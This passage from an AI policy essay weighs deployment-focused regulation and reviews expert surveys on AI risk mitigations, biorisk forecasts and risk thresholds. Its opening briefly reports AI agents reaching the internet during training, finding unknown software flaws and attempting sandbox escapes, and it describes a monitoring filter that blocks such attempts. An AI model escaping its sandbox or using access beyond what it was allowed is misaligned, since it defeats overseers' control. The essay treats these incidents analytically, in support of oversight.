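On the whole, the incidents support a wider definition of deployment. Most of the problems came from how companies ran their models. They left connections open, unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks, and kept going after warnings. Rules could address all of this without controlling what anyone studies. Deployment would begin whenever a large developer runs a model that can act on other computers, including when its staff or contractors use it. The definition would also have to cover some training runs, since agents at OpenAI were reaching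 the internet during training in May. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would exempt the hospital and most universities.

Developers could already meet many of the obvious duties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a filter can stay on while the usual safeguards are off, because it doesn't interfere with testing the model's abilities inside the sandbox. The law could also require a company to pause a test after a serious alert and to tell victims and regulators within days. Like a ban on self-improving AI, these rules would do little without inspectors, or at least protected whistleblowers.

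The case for limiting research would become stronger if models kept escaping from well-built and well-monitored sandboxes. In its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic has found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. At OpenAI, though, agents found flaws that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about, and future models will be better at finding such flaws.

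## Expert judgements of which measures work

Researchers have measured how a data filter affects a model and how a privacy law affects an app market, but these studies don't compare how well measures from different stages protect against the same danger. Researchers can ask experts to make that comparison in surveys. The answers are opinions, and experts have a mixed record of predicting what AI will do, so it matters who answered and how the researchers worded the questions.

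### Twenty-seven measures compared

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 steps that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each step would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The table gives the percentage who agreed strongly or somewhat.

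| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessment before release | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Outside audit before release | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Investment in safety relative to capabilities | 71 | 62 | 79 | 70 |
| Filtering requests and answers | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 |
| Restricting capabilities | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
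| Checking customers' identity | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 |
| Staged release | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 |
| Curating training data | 51 | 41 | 71 | 66 |

The experts also chose the first three measures most often when each picked ten to combine. Many experts compared incident reporting with the system in aviation, and several wanted companies to report near misses too. The experts worried that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it, and that outside auditors have no standard methods.

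All three measures mainly produce information, which reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff received a security alert but let the test continue. Still, information is useful whichever stage turns out to need controls, which may be why experts with very different worries rated these measures highly.

Experts rated data curation higher than staged release against CBRN threats and bias, but lower on the other two risks. The gaps are small, and the one for CBRN threats, 71% against 62%, is a difference of seven people. Data controls had the strongest support on bias, where 36 of the 76 experts strongly agreed that curation would help, more than for any other measure. On democracy, which was Harari's concern, curation was among the five lowest-rated measures. The survey item was about what goes into training, however, and none of the 27 measures was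 a privacy rule.

The ratings for restricting capabilities varied most with the kind of harm. Three quarters of the experts thought this would reduce CBRN threats, but only a third thought it would reduce bias. That makes sense, because even a model without advanced capabilities can treat loan applicants unfairly.

Only half of the experts thought that unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, would reduce CBRN threats. A year later, *Deep Ignorance* supported their doubts by finding that the effects of filtering training data withstood further training much better than safeguards added afterwards. This is some reason to trust the experts on technical questions. Registering large training runs in advance, the item closest to compute controls, also got little support, between 32% and 46%.

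The survey had no item on which research directions are safer. The closest item, investment in safety relative to capabilities, ranked above both staged release and data curation on all four risks. This gives some support to Li's side of the argument, but the item is about how much companies spend, not what they spend it on. The survey covered only what AI companies do, so it left out public research funding and DNA screening.

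Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating what a measure could achieve at best, but they leave out how easy it would be to regulate, and Harari chose data because he thought it the easiest factor to regulate. They probably also made promises such as OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research, which the company did not keep, look more effective than they are. The experts could mark a measure as technically infeasible, but at least 91% considered each one feasible.

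The researchers invited 303 people, and 76 replied. About 40% of them worked in universities and a similar share in non-profits, but only six worked in industry. Safety specialists made up 38% of the group, and they may be more worried about AI than others in the field. All 76 experts rated measures against CBRN threats, though only 12 specialised in them.

### How much risk safeguards could remove

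Widespread agreement that a measure works doesn't show how large its effect is. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The superforecasters were generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

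The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. With a set of safeguards in place, it fell to 0.4%.

AI therefore added 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of those points, or about 89%. If these yearly chances stayed the same for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% without the new AI ability, 12% with it, and 4% with both the ability and the safeguards. The calculation compares medians, so it may not match the reduction that any individual expert expected.

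*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, describes the safeguards. Frontier developers would have to keep their models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safety training. Major economies would also require synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders.

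The 0.4% figure is for all of these measures together, so it doesn't show which of them matter most. Suppose the controls on models and the screening of DNA orders each independently stopped two thirds of the added risk. Together they would leave a ninth of it (⅓ × ⅓) and stop 89%. But the total would be the same if screening stopped 89% and the controls on models did nothing. A government with money for only one of them would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

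The difference matters more in late 2026 than it did when the experts answered. Downloadable models now follow the best closed ones so quickly that frontier developers can't keep an ability from the public for long by closing their own weights. Governments can still make screening compulsory. Most of the benefit is therefore still achievable if screening accounts for most of the 89%, but much of it may no longer be if closed weights do.

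The study also didn't cover restricting biological data or changing what scientists study, so it is evidence that experts expect a lot from controls on finished models and DNA orders, but not that they expect more from these than from data controls. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in January 2026 similarly favoured layers of defence, including safeguards on models, limits on access and DNA screening. They also noted that hands-on laboratory skill and uncertain biological data make it hard to measure how much AI helps an attacker, and therefore to tell whether any layer is working.

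### How accurate the forecasters were

Nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year against a single year's outcome. But the forecasters also made predictions that researchers could check, and those had large errors in both directions.

The survey participants expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

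They also expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table compares the median forecasts with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
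| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The superforecasters made the most accurate predictions but still expected AI to double the success rate. There were only 17 virologists, so chance could explain much of the difference between the groups.

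Both mistakes could come from overestimating how closely knowledge and practical skill are linked. This is a reason to be careful with any survey whose conclusions about the danger of AI are based on AI's test scores.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure deserves little confidence because the earlier group badly misjudged the pace of AI.

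The forecasters agreed much more closely on how a given ability would affect risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a trial in which half of the novices with AI succeeded, their median risk estimate rose to 1.3%. The earlier experts had said 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza. The two scenarios differ, and both estimates could be wrong, but their similarity suggests that they are more than random guesses.

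In the first study, the median expert said the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had passed that test by the time of the second survey, yet the forecasters began with a median of 0.3%, even though the second survey used a broader definition of a major outbreak. The second survey's forecasters were a different mix of people, and some may not have known about the test result. But people probably also give a development too much weight when asked to imagine it on its own. The same could be true of safeguards, in which case 89% is too optimistic.

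### The survey of 272 experts

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole range of dangers from AI. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a group answers the same questions several times without meeting.

In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw everyone else's ratings and reasons, without names, and could change their own ratings. They repeated this in November. Anonymity keeps an expert's fame from swaying the group, and the repeated rounds clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question, but the method can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

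For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to democracy or rights on a similar scale.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
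|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These reductions are only about half of the 89% in the biology study, but the two can't be compared directly. The biology experts considered specific safeguards against a specific danger. Saeri and colleagues defined pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so each expert had to imagine the measures, and one may have pictured a few audits while another pictured a new regulator. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, so their results can't help anyone choose between research, data and deployment.

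It does suggest which problems experts consider hard to solve. The risk from concentration of power, Harari's main worry, fell the least of the four. One expert called it "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. The risk from competition fell the most, although Harari expected that the cooperation needed to reduce it would fail. Saeri and colleagues can't say whether the size of a reduction reflects how easy experts think a risk is to address. Risks that start high also have more room to fall, but that doesn't explain why the risk from competition fell further than risks that started higher.

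The percentages warrant caution. A financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, just as a million deaths do, so 21.5% is not the chance of mass death. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If nine experts said 5% and one said 80%, the average would be 12.5%, though the typical answer would still be 5%. The experts did disagree most about how likely catastrophe was.

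The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often choose a speciality because it worries them. Some nominated themselves for the study, and 79% lived in Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The experts also rated how responsible seven groups were for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated about the same. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Some experts said that developers make the design choices that everyone else depends on, and that only governments can make developers bear the consequences.

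This is an argument for putting duties on the companies that build models, whether those duties concern training data, testing or release. The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to suppliers of computing power and data. Controls on inputs could still be useful, because a chip maker may bear little blame for a cyberattack and still be the easiest company for a regulator to inspect. The questionnaire also put suppliers of data and computing power in one group, so we can't tell whether the experts saw any difference between them.

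### Pausing development or restricting use

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking when regulators should act. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 166 experts about thresholds, which are limits set in advance that trigger extra precautions when a system crosses them. A threshold might be an amount of training compute, a dangerous ability or an estimated level of risk.

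The experts generally agreed that different decisions need different thresholds, rather than choosing between limiting development and limiting use. One threshold might determine whether a company has to pause development, and another whether it may release the finished system. For example, a model that could help someone attack a power grid might be too dangerous to sell but acceptable to study in a secure laboratory.

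The experts were divided on compute thresholds, which are easy to check but soon become outdated. Most agreed that compute alone should never decide whether a system is unacceptably dangerous. This is compatible with using compute as a point of control, since a large training run can be a good reason to examine a model more closely even though it doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

Most experts also agreed that a company whose system crosses a threshold should make this public and tell the organisations concerned, but they could not agree on what else it should do. This is a practical problem because a threshold that triggers only an announcement leaves the company to decide whether to stop. The experts also warned that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit.

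Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have encouraged support for thresholds. They asked participants how to design thresholds, but not whether thresholds were a good idea for any particular problem. Some participants questioned this without being asked.

The researchers also held a public consultation, but people chose whether to take part, so it can't show what the wider public would prefer. Ordinary polls about whether AI is moving too fast can't show this either. Someone who says yes may want companies to stop building more powerful models, or may only want stricter rules on how schools and employers use existing ones. To separate the two, pollsters would have to describe both kinds of limit, including what people would give up under each, and ask which they would accept.
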